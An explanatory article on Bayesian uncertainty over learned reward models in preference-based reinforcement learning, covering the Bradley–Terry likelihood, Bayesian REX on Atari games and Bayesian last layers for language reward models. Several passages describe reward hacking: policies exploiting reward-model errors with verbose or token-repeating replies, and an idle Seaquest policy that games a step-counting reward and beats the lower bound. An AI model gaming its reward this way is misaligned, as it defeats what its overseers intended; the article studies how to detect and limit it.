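# Bayesian posteriors over learned reward functions in preference-based reinforcement learning

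## What is a posterior over reward functions, and why keep one?

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, the rule that picks a system's next action. A reward function assigns a number to each step the policy takes in its environment, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. For many tasks, the reward function is too hard to write by hand. A programmer can use a video game's score as the reward, but would struggle to write a formula for what makes a backflip look right or an answer helpful. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of items.

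*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. The system showed a person two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one to two seconds, and the person picked the better clip, marked a tie or declined to compare. A network called the reward model learned to score behaviour, giving preferred clips higher scores. A separate network, the policy, trained on those scores and produced new behaviour, and the person then compared clips of some of it. Contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach the system a backflip.

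The same loop, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later helped turn raw language models into chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one of several training stages, which also include reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

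Each answer from an annotator is one comparison, a label recording which of two items the person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", but the user preferred GPT-4's reply, which named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking recent sources. The preferred reply was more up to date, longer and more cautious. The label does not record why the user chose it, so a reward function that favored any one of these qualities would fit the label equally well.

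### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

Learning from such labels takes an assumption about how rewards give rise to answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. If $A$ is a clip, $r(A)$ is the sum of the rewards of its steps.

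Ordinary training fits the network weights by maximising the probability of the observed labels, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this is logistic regression on reward differences. For language, engineers usually take a pretrained model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that has a single output. The reward is then $\eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the model's internal feature vector for prompt $x$ and reply $y$, and $\eta$ is the new layer's weight vector.

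Training in this way yields a single reward function, which gives each reply one score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, argues that these pointwise predictions ignore the uncertainty that comes from training on a finite sample of something as large as natural language. A reply much like the training data and a reply unlike anything in it can both receive a reward of 3.1, and the score doesn't show that the second is less certain.

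### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian treatment keeps many candidate reward functions and weights them by how well they fit. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a candidate and $D$ for the comparisons. The prior $p(\theta)$ gives the candidates' probabilities before any labels arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a candidate assigned to the labels the annotators actually gave: one Bradley–Terry factor per comparison, multiplied together. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

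$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta),$$

and the setting where the posterior density peaks is the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights approximates the MAP estimate and throws the rest of the posterior away.

To predict a new comparison, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all the candidates, each weighted by its posterior probability. This average is the posterior predictive:

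$$p(y \mid Q, D) = \int p(y \mid Q, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta,$$

where $Q$ is the new pair and $y$ its label.

In a simple example, there are two candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of one half. The first gives A a margin of +1 over B, and the second gives it a margin of −1. An annotator then prefers A. That label has a probability of 0.73 under the first function and 0.27 under the second. Before rounding, the ratio of these probabilities is exactly $e$, about 2.72, so the label multiplies the odds on the first function by $e$. A second identical label brings the odds to $e^2$, about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88.

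Now take a new pair, C and D, on which the two functions give margins of +2 and −2. The first function predicts that the annotator will prefer C with probability 0.88, and the second predicts 0.12. (The first function's posterior probability is also 0.88 because both are $\sigma(2)$.) Weighting each prediction by its function's posterior probability gives 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79. Someone who kept only the first function would expect to be wrong about C and D one time in eight, while someone who kept both would expect to be wrong one time in five. The difference comes from the 12% chance that the first function is the wrong one, and it shrinks with more data. After five labels for A in a row, the first function would have probability 0.993 and the weighted average would be 0.876, close to the first function's 0.881.

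### Two kinds of uncertainty

More labels will not push that prediction much above 0.88, because the remaining 12% comes from the annotator's inconsistency. Statisticians call this randomness in the labels aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more comparisons would reduce it. A Bayesian model represents its epistemic uncertainty with the posterior over its parameters.

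A single predicted probability cannot tell the two apart. Go back to the start of the example, with both functions equally likely, and imagine two candidate questions for the annotator. On one pair both functions give a margin of zero. On the other they give +5 and −5. The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both cases, yet the first question is a coin toss whose answer would teach nothing, while the answer to the second would all but settle which function is right. Entropy, which measures the unpredictability of a label in bits, separates them:

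$$\text{epistemic part} = H\big(\text{average prediction}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(\text{each candidate's prediction}\big)$$

The pair with zero margins scores 0 bits, and the pair with margins of ±5 scores 0.94 bits. For C and D after two labels, the total uncertainty is 0.74 bits, of which 0.53 comes from label noise and 0.21 from uncertainty about the reward function.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and features and as epistemic under another. If half the annotators like brief replies and half like long ones, a reward model with no information about who is answering can only treat their disagreement as noise. If the annotator's identity is added to the inputs, the model can learn much of what it had treated as noise. Designers also choose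 which part of the model represents each kind of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) puts the aleatoric part in a random internal representation of the text and the epistemic part in the weights of the final layer.

### What comparisons cannot settle

Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the learned rewards to zero mean and a constant spread. In language tasks, annotators compare replies to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own arbitrary constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) observes that when engineers combine several reward models, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless if the models have different constants. It adds a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the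 two rewards in each pair towards zero.

The likelihood is flat along any direction in parameter space that leaves all reward differences between replies to the same prompt unchanged, so comparisons never narrow the distribution along that direction. If the prior treats that direction as independent of the others, the posterior along it is the same as the prior. The error bar on the reward of a single reply can therefore include uncertainty that no amount of labelling would remove. The error bar on the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt is usually safer to use, because the constant they share cancels.

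Choices alone also don't determine the scale of the reward. A more general version of the model divides the margin by a temperature $T$, where a higher $T$ means a noisier annotator. (Some papers multiply by a coefficient $\beta$ instead, and others write $\beta$ for the divisor.) *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Separating the two therefore requires an extra constraint. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise reports that estimating an annotator's precision requires a known reward function to calibrate against. Most work sets $T = 1$, so the scale of the learned rewards also reflects the annotator's noise.

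That convention affects how quickly a posterior narrows when the prior fixes the size of the margins. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every margin. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which this lowers the rate at which annotators label a pair correctly from 90% to 75%. In the two-function case, assuming the annotator has $T = 2$ would make each label multiply the odds by 1.65 instead of 2.72, so the same two labels would bring the probability of the first function to 0.73 instead of 0.88.

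Noise in an annotator's choices makes it possible to learn the scale of the rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons could reveal. A perfectly consistent annotator reveals only an ordering, which stays the same if all the rewards are doubled. If the annotator errs more often on close calls, in exactly the Bradley–Terry pattern and with a known temperature, the error rate also reveals the size of each margin. If these noisy comparisons can include any fragment of behaviour, even a single step compared with no steps, they also determine the additive constant in the reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that these results depend heavily on the precise form of the noise, which real people are unlikely to match.

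Christiano and colleagues modified that form by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice. This limits how much a single label can change the posterior. Under the plain model, a label on the pair with margins of ±5 multiplies the odds between the two reward functions by $e^5$, about 148, because the label has probability 0.993 under one function and 0.007 under the other. With a 10% chance of random answers, those probabilities must stay between 0.05 and 0.95, so no single label can multiply the odds by more than 19.

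### What a posterior is for

A posterior helps choose which comparisons to request. Each comparison carries at most one bit and labelling takes people's time, so it makes sense to request the most informative ones. An acquisition function scores unlabelled pairs by how informative their labels are expected to be. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use the epistemic part of the entropy defined above, which they call information gain, and estimate it from reward models sampled from the posterior. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same criterion to a robot whose prior is tight on some reward weights and flat on others. The criterion then automatically selects pairs of trajectories that differ in the features whose weights have a flat prior.

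A posterior can also flag inputs unlike the training data, which matters because optimisation exploits a reward model's mistakes. The simplest optimiser, best-of-n sampling, draws n replies to a prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. A larger n makes it more likely that the reward model overrates the chosen reply. Pushing a learned reward so high that true quality falls is called overoptimisation. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident replies that score well but are unhelpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

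*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The experimenters trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, then tracked both scores as they optimised a policy against the proxy. The gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, and later declined. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the number of comparisons, $M$. With a divergence budget of $K$, they found that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, which closely fitted their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. If data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the attainable gain by only about 40%. Their theorem assumes that the pairs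 are chosen without information about the rewards, so it does not show how much an acquisition function could gain.

A natural defence is to distrust high scores that come with high uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) replaces the reward $\hat r$ in best-of-n sampling with $\hat r - \lambda\alpha$, where $\alpha$ estimates the uncertainty about a reply and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The standard deviation of the reward under a posterior could serve as $\alpha$. It helps only if it is larger for unfamiliar replies, which Bayes' rule does not guarantee for an approximate posterior over a neural network.

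The remaining use of the posterior is to put a lower bound on a policy's value. The bound is a low percentile of the policy's values under many reward functions sampled from the posterior. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) showed that such bounds were feasible for agents that learn Atari games from images. In the two-function example, a policy might beat a rival by 2 under the first function and lose by 2 under the second. After two labels, the MAP estimate of its advantage is +2 and the posterior mean is about +1.5, but the 95% lower bound is −2 because the second function still has a 12% probability. After five labels for A, that probability is below 1% and the bound rises to +2.

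### Why every method approximates

With two candidate reward functions, the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum of two terms. A neural network's weights are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral over all of them, and even a crude grid of ten values for each of 20 weights has $10^{20}$ points. The posterior from a Gaussian prior and Bradley–Terry likelihood has no closed form, even when the reward is linear. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the exact posterior as intractable for all but the simplest networks. Long sampling runs can approach it, and the studies that have carried them out found that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the result.

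The difficulty remains when we summarise the posterior as a Gaussian, because the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. For a language model with 7 billion weights, it would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The final layer of a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has only 4,096 weights, based on the feature size that Liu and colleagues list. Its covariance matrix has about 17 million entries, which fit easily in a computer's memory.

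Every practical method therefore involves choosing which weights to treat as uncertain and how to approximate the posterior over them. Bayesian reward extrapolation freezes a network's features and samples the weights of the last layer; *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) drew 200,000 such samples. A Bayesian last layer for a language model also limits uncertainty to the last layer's weights, but can use a Gaussian instead of samples. Laplace approximations can extend the Gaussian to an adapter, a small set of low-rank weights trained on top of a frozen model. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during prediction and uses the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty, while ensembles train several reward models or heads and use their disagreement. Zhou and Biyik track a Gaussian over a few directions in the space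 of all the network's weights. Each method treats whatever it holds fixed as known, so its error bars don't account for mistakes there.

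## How does Bayesian reward extrapolation sample rewards for Atari games?

Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, samples from a posterior over the 64 last-layer weights of a network that assigns rewards to Atari screens. Daniel Brown and colleagues built it for imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by watching others do it. They wanted the agent to learn the games without seeing the score, and they wanted a lower bound on how well a policy would do. Earlier Bayesian methods for imitation worked only on small problems.

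### The bottleneck in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which record the actions an expert took in various states, and infers the reward function that the expert was pursuing. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem a Bayesian form. They assumed that an expert in state $s$ picks action $a$ with probability

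$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the total reward, under $R$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert. To compute $Q^*_R$ for a proposed reward function, a program must first find the best policy for it, which is a full control problem. A sampler proposes thousands of reward functions, so this takes a lot of computation.

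Ramachandran and Amir reduced the computation by changing the reward function only slightly at each step. The best policy then usually changes little, so their sampler could update the old policy instead of starting again. They ran it on problems with up to 1,000 states. Atari games have vastly more. According to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, the main paper on Bayesian REX, a single sample takes over ten hours of reinforcement learning on a GPU. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take more than a century.

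Bayesian REX avoids the control problem by learning from trajectories (recorded runs of play) and labels that mark which of two trajectories is better. Its likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, with a coefficient $\beta$ multiplying the difference between the two trajectories' total rewards. To evaluate it, one only has to add up the proposed rewards along each recording and compare the totals, without finding a policy or running the game. The idea came from T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), a 2019 method that trains a single reward network on ranked demonstrations.

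A ranking gives less information than an optimal demonstration, and Brown and colleagues measured the difference on 100 random gridworlds small enough for the older method. With two demonstrations, Bayesian REX had only one comparison to learn from, and its policies fell short of the best possible value by 1.779 on average. The older method fell short by 0.044 with two optimal demonstrations. With ten demonstrations the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.019 and 0.020. When both received 20 poor demonstrations with a ranking, Bayesian REX fell short by 0.006 and the older method, which treats demonstrations as near-optimal, fell short by 3.078. The new likelihood therefore suits people who have many mediocre demonstrations and know which are better.

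### From pixels to 64 features

The reward network reads four consecutive greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, and compresses them into a vector of 64 features, $\phi(s)$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top \phi(s)$. If the features leave out something that matters in the game, no choice of weights can put it back, and there were only 12 demonstrations per game from which to learn them. Training on the ranking alone risked overfitting to those 12. Brown and colleagues therefore added four self-supervised losses, whose targets come from the recordings themselves. The network had to predict, from its features:

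- which action the player took between two successive moments, which depends on the player's own movement;
- what would follow a given action, which depends on short-term changes in the game;
- how many steps separate two moments of the same game, which depends on long-term progress;
- the original frames, which discourages the network from discarding anything.

Every prediction except the frame reconstruction came from a single linear layer on top of the features. This encourages the network to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use. For most games, training made one pass through 60,000 pairs of snippets that were each 50 to 100 steps long. Brown and colleagues then froze everything except $w$.

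### The sampler

Because the reward is linear in the features, a trajectory's total reward is

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} w^\top \phi(s) = w^\top \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s)$$

The summed features $\Phi_\tau$ don't depend on $w$, so the program computes them once per trajectory and stores them. Suppose there are $m$ demonstrations of $T$ steps, $k$ features and $N$ samples, and one pass through the network takes $|R_\theta|$ operations. If any weight in the network could change, each sample would need a new pass for every step of every demonstration, or $O(mTN|R_\theta|)$ operations in total. Caching reduces this to $O(mT|R_\theta| + mkN)$. For 12 demonstrations of 1,000 steps and 100,000 samples, it reduces 1.2 billion passes to 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications. Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop without using its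 GPU.

The samples come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general recipe: start at a random point, generate a random neighbour, move to it according to a probabilistic rule, and repeat. Bayesian REX does this as follows:

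1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of the current weights $w$, then divide by the vector's length. Call the result $\tilde w$.
2. Compute the ratio of posterior densities, $\rho = \dfrac{P(D \mid \tilde w)\,P(\tilde w)}{P(D \mid w)\,P(w)}$.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below $\rho$, move to $\tilde w$. Otherwise stay at $w$ and record it again.

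The walk always moves to a proposed point if it is more probable than the current one, and moves to one that is half as probable half the time. This rule uses only the ratio of the two points' posterior probabilities. The intractable integral in Bayes' rule would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and MCMC can sample from a posterior with no closed form.

For most games, Brown and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.005 and ran 200,000 steps. They dropped the first 5,000, during which the walk may still depend on its random start, and kept one in 20 of the rest, which leaves 9,750 samples. The choice of $\sigma$ is a compromise. As *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a walk with large jumps rejects most of them, while small jumps produce tightly correlated samples. (That paper uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead, which follows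 the gradient of the posterior to reach distant but probable points.)

Bayesian REX takes small steps, since noise of 0.005 in each of 64 coordinates moves a weight vector of length 1 by only about 0.04. In directions that the rankings leave open, the walk would need over a thousand steps before its position no longer depended on its starting point, even if every step were accepted. The 9,750 samples therefore provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent samples. There is little evidence that the walk covers the posterior. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, the 2019 workshop version, plots three of its 65 weights for Breakout and reports that they appear to mix rapidly.

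Dividing by length in step 1 fixes the scale of the rewards. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) explains why a bound needs a fixed scale. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every policy's shortfall ten times larger, so the shortfall could otherwise be any size. Because Bayesian REX fixes the length and sets $\beta$ to 1, the size of the margins, and therefore the width of the posterior, depends partly on the scale of the features, which was not chosen for that purpose.

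The prior is flat, except that the lowest-ranked demonstration must have a total reward of at least zero. Brown and colleagues added this constraint to get rewards that work well in reinforcement learning.

### A policy's value as a dot product

The linear form also makes policies cheap to evaluate. A policy's value is its expected total reward over a game,

$$V^\pi = w^\top \Phi_\pi$$

where $\Phi_\pi$ is the expected sum of features when the policy plays. Brown and colleagues estimated $\Phi_\pi$ from 100 games. If the sampled weight vectors are the rows of a matrix $W$, the product $W\Phi_\pi$ lists the policy's value under every sampled reward function. A general reward network would require a separate evaluation for each sample.

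To find the lower bound, we sort the policy's sampled values. With 10,000 samples, the 5th percentile is roughly the 500th-lowest value, and under the posterior there is a 95% probability that the policy's true value is higher. The paper calls this the 0.05 value at risk. It is in the units of the learned reward, so we can use it to rank policies but not to predict game scores.

### Scores in five games

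The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent saved at 12 points in its training. Brown and colleagues ranked them by game score, so all 66 pairwise comparisons were correct and needed no human labels. They hid the score and the number of lives from the learner, then trained new policies for 50 million frames on either the posterior mean of the reward or the MAP estimate. Using the mean has a theoretical justification, because Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected value over the posterior.

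| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

The paper's appendix prints the same scores with the mean and MAP columns swapped. The order above is probably right, because a separate evaluation of the Enduro policies gives 497 for the mean reward and 134 for the MAP reward. Separate evaluations on Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders also support this order. The Beam Rider evaluation reverses it, but the two policies' scores are so close that chance could explain the reversal.

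Both versions beat the best demonstration in every game, though the MAP policy did so only narrowly on Seaquest. The mean reward beat T-REX in three of the five games. This is weak evidence for keeping a posterior, because Bayesian REX also used different features and passed its rewards to the policy without T-REX's sigmoid. Neither way of using the posterior was consistently better. The mean did better in three games in 2020, while the MAP estimate did better in four of the same five games in the workshop version. Each average covers 30 plays of a game, and the reported spreads do not show how much a second training run would have changed the averages.

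Brown and colleagues also tested what each kind of pre-training contributed. The table gives the better of the mean and MAP scores in each case, so the swapped columns don't affect it.

| Game | Ranking loss only | Self-supervised losses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

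The self-supervised losses alone failed badly in three games, so the ranking loss accounts for most of the performance. Adding the self-supervised losses to the ranking loss clearly helped on Beam Rider and hurt on Space Invaders, and the other differences are small. Other details also matter, because the workshop version learned its features from the ranking alone too, and its best score on Beam Rider was only 1,843.

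### A policy that does nothing

To test the bounds, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score and saved it at four stages, from A (weakest) to D (strongest). They also added a policy that does nothing, which scored zero in all five games. Idling is a simple way to exploit a reward function that gives a little for each step, because an idle player survives for a very long time in some games.

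| Game | Idle policy: steps | Idle policy: mean value | Idle policy: bound | Policy A: bound | Policy D: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 48.2 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 10.8 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 20.6 | 63.8 |

The paper highlights Beam Rider as a success. Idling looks better than policy D by posterior mean (policy D's is 57.6), but far worse than policy A by the lower bound. When divided by the number of steps, the mean reward for idling is about +0.001 and the 5th percentile is about −0.016, so the sampled reward functions disagree about whether an idle step is slightly good or slightly bad. Over 100,000 steps, this small disagreement adds up to a very large gap between the mean and the lower bound.

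The lower bound failed on Seaquest. It was 842.5 for the idle policy and 25.3 for policy D, so anyone choosing a policy by this bound would have chosen to do nothing. Both policies had a mean reward of 0.025 per step. The learned reward mostly counted time steps, and nearly all the sampled reward functions agreed on this, so the posterior didn't reveal the problem. Adding one 3,000-step recording of idling to the ranked demonstrations and sampling again lowered the idle policy's mean to −321.7 and its bound to −578.2. This fix was simple, but it required someone to suspect idling first.

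In the other three games the bound added less. On Enduro and Space Invaders, the posterior mean already placed idling below policy A. On Breakout, the bound moved idling from above policy D to just above policy A, which is still too high. (The workshop version let the idle policy run for 99,994 steps on Breakout and got a bound of −134.9, below every real policy.)

Breakout also produced a false alarm. The policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401, about ten times as much as policy D, but had the lowest bound, −370.2. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about hitting the upper rows of bricks. A low bound can therefore result from unfamiliar play as well as bad play. Brown and colleagues then added one game by this policy, ranked above the original demonstrations, and one idle game, ranked below them. The bounds changed to 289.1 for this policy and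 −13.5 for idle play.

### Trajectory length

Bayesian REX compares whole games, and better players usually last longer. A bonus of $c$ per step adds $c$ times the difference in length to the margin between two games, so a reward function that mostly counts steps can fit the ranking well. The prior may also favor such functions, since it rules out reward functions that give the worst demonstration a negative total reward.

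Human play on Space Invaders shows that a recording's length can affect its bound. One of the researchers recorded several styles of play, including hiding behind a barrier without shooting and shooting only the aliens in two columns. Hiding scored nothing but lasted 938 steps, and its bound was 39.0. Shooting at two columns scored 315 in 728 steps, and its bound was 25.9. When Brown and colleagues cut every recording to its first 600 steps, the bound for hiding fell to 13.8, below the 15.0 for shooting at two columns. The three highest-scoring styles then had the three highest bounds, though the gaps were small.

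Comparing policies over equal lengths does not always rank them correctly. In another test on Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of several policies. One trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and had a bound of 19.5, while one trained on the learned MAP reward earned only 649 points but had a bound of 38.1. The bound did rank a third policy, which dodged between enemy firing lanes and scored almost nothing, below both.

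### Are the bounds guarantees?

Brown and colleagues wanted a lower bound that the true value exceeds with probability at least 95%. The 5th percentile of the samples is such a bound only if the posterior is right. In their conclusion, they list good features, a rapidly mixing random walk, and accurate preferences as conditions. In Seaquest, probably either the features weren't good enough or the comparisons needed to tell idling from play were missing, and nothing in the output revealed this.

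Two choices in the method can also make the posterior too narrow. It uses the same 12 demonstrations to learn the features and to infer the weights. And it multiplies 66 likelihood factors as if they came from independent comparisons, although they all follow from a single ranking of the 12 demonstrations, which carries at most 29 bits of information.

Calibration is easier to check in gridworlds than on Atari. Brown and Niekum drew the true reward at random in 200 gridworlds and used the older Bayesian method to compute upper limits on a policy's shortfall. Limits at the 95th percentile held in 98% of trials, but those trials used the true features and an optimal demonstrator. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and the model's confidence in it was still set high, the true shortfall often exceeded the limit. Lower confidence settings made the limits accurate again. On Atari,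 the learned reward and the game score have no common unit, so the experiments could check only whether the bounds ranked policies correctly.

### What later work built on it

Bayesian REX evaluates a policy's risk after training. The next step was to train policies that avoid the risk. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) proposed maximising a mixture of two quantities,

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[V^\pi] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V^\pi]$$

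where the conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average value under the worst $1-\alpha$ share of reward functions. That method needed discrete states and a known model of the environment. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both restrictions and used Bayesian REX to supply the posterior.

In one test by Javed and colleagues, a simulated robot arm learned from five comparisons, none of which showed the arm entering a certain region. The sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1, with an average slightly above zero. A policy trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 steps per episode there, while the risk-averse policy spent 1.7 and reached the target at least as well. In a second test, a robot that learned from three comparisons picked up 8.4 pieces of rubbish with the risk-averse objective and 1.6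 with the mean reward. On Atari Boxing, the risk-averse policy scored 23.9, and no other method scored above 1.7. These are large gains from the same posterior, but the reward functions had only two or three hand-made features, and the rubbish and Boxing results are for the best value of $\lambda$. Javed and colleagues left learning from pixels to future work.

MCMC over the last layer is also used as a baseline for methods that choose their own comparisons. It loses its speed advantage in this setting because the posterior changes with every label. Zhou and Biyik found that MCMC needed more than a thousand steps to converge after each new answer, which made it over 40 times slower than their method. Using a Gaussian over the last-layer weights avoids MCMC's random walk.

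## How does a Bayesian last layer put error bars on a language reward model?

A Bayesian last layer holds a reward model's features fixed, as Bayesian REX does, and uses a formula to find a Gaussian distribution over the final layer's weights.

### From the best weights to a Gaussian

As before, the reward is linear: $r = w^\top z$, where $z$ is the language model's feature vector for a prompt and reply, also called an embedding. For the $i$-th comparison, let $d_i$ be the embedding of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry probability of the label is then $\sigma(w^\top d_i)$. The prior on $w$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and precision $\lambda$, so each weight starts with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

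$$J(w) = -\sum_i \log \sigma(w^\top d_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

With fixed features, $J$ is bowl-shaped, and its only minimum is the MAP estimate $\hat w$.

The Laplace approximation replaces $J$ with a parabola that has the same height and curvature at the minimum. The matrix of second derivatives there, called the Hessian, is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i \omega_i\, d_i d_i^\top, \qquad \omega_i = \sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big), \qquad m_i = \hat w^\top d_i$$

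The exponential of a negative parabola is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior is $\mathcal N(\hat w, H^{-1})$. The standard deviation of a single reward is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$. *RewardUQ* uses this derivation for its Bayesian linear head.

Each comparison adds curvature only along its own $d_i$, in proportion to the weight $\omega_i$. This weight is 0.25 when the margin $m_i$ is zero, 0.105 when it is 2 and 0.0066 when it is 5. A label that the reward model already predicts with 99% confidence does little to narrow down $w$, because all the nearby weight vectors predict it almost equally well.

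The error bar is therefore small for embeddings that resemble the differences in the training data and large for those that point in other directions. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) similarly describes the last-layer embedding as a feature map for a measure of similarity. Its method penalises replies whose embeddings are unlike those in the training data.

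### Eight comparisons and two features

Suppose the embedding has two features, $\lambda = 1$, and we have eight comparisons. In each one the items differ by $(1, 0)$, and the first item wins seven times. Without a prior, the best first weight would be $\log 7$, or 1.95, which reproduces the observed win rate of 7/8. The prior shrinks it to about 1.06. The second weight stays at zero because the items never differ in the second feature.

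At a margin of 1.06, each comparison adds 0.191 to the first entry of $H$. Eight of them add 1.53, so $H \approx \text{diag}(2.53, 1)$. The first weight has a standard deviation of 0.63, and the second still has its prior standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian is a good approximation because numerical integration of the exact posterior gives the first weight a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.64.

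For a new pair that differs by $d$, the margin has mean $\mu = \hat w^\top d$ and variance $s^2 = d^\top H^{-1} d$. To predict the label, we average the sigmoid over this Gaussian. The integral has no closed form, but a standard approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)\big] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

| New pair differs by | MAP margin | Standard deviation of margin | Plug-in probability | Averaged probability |
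|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| (1, 3) | 1.06 | 3.07 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

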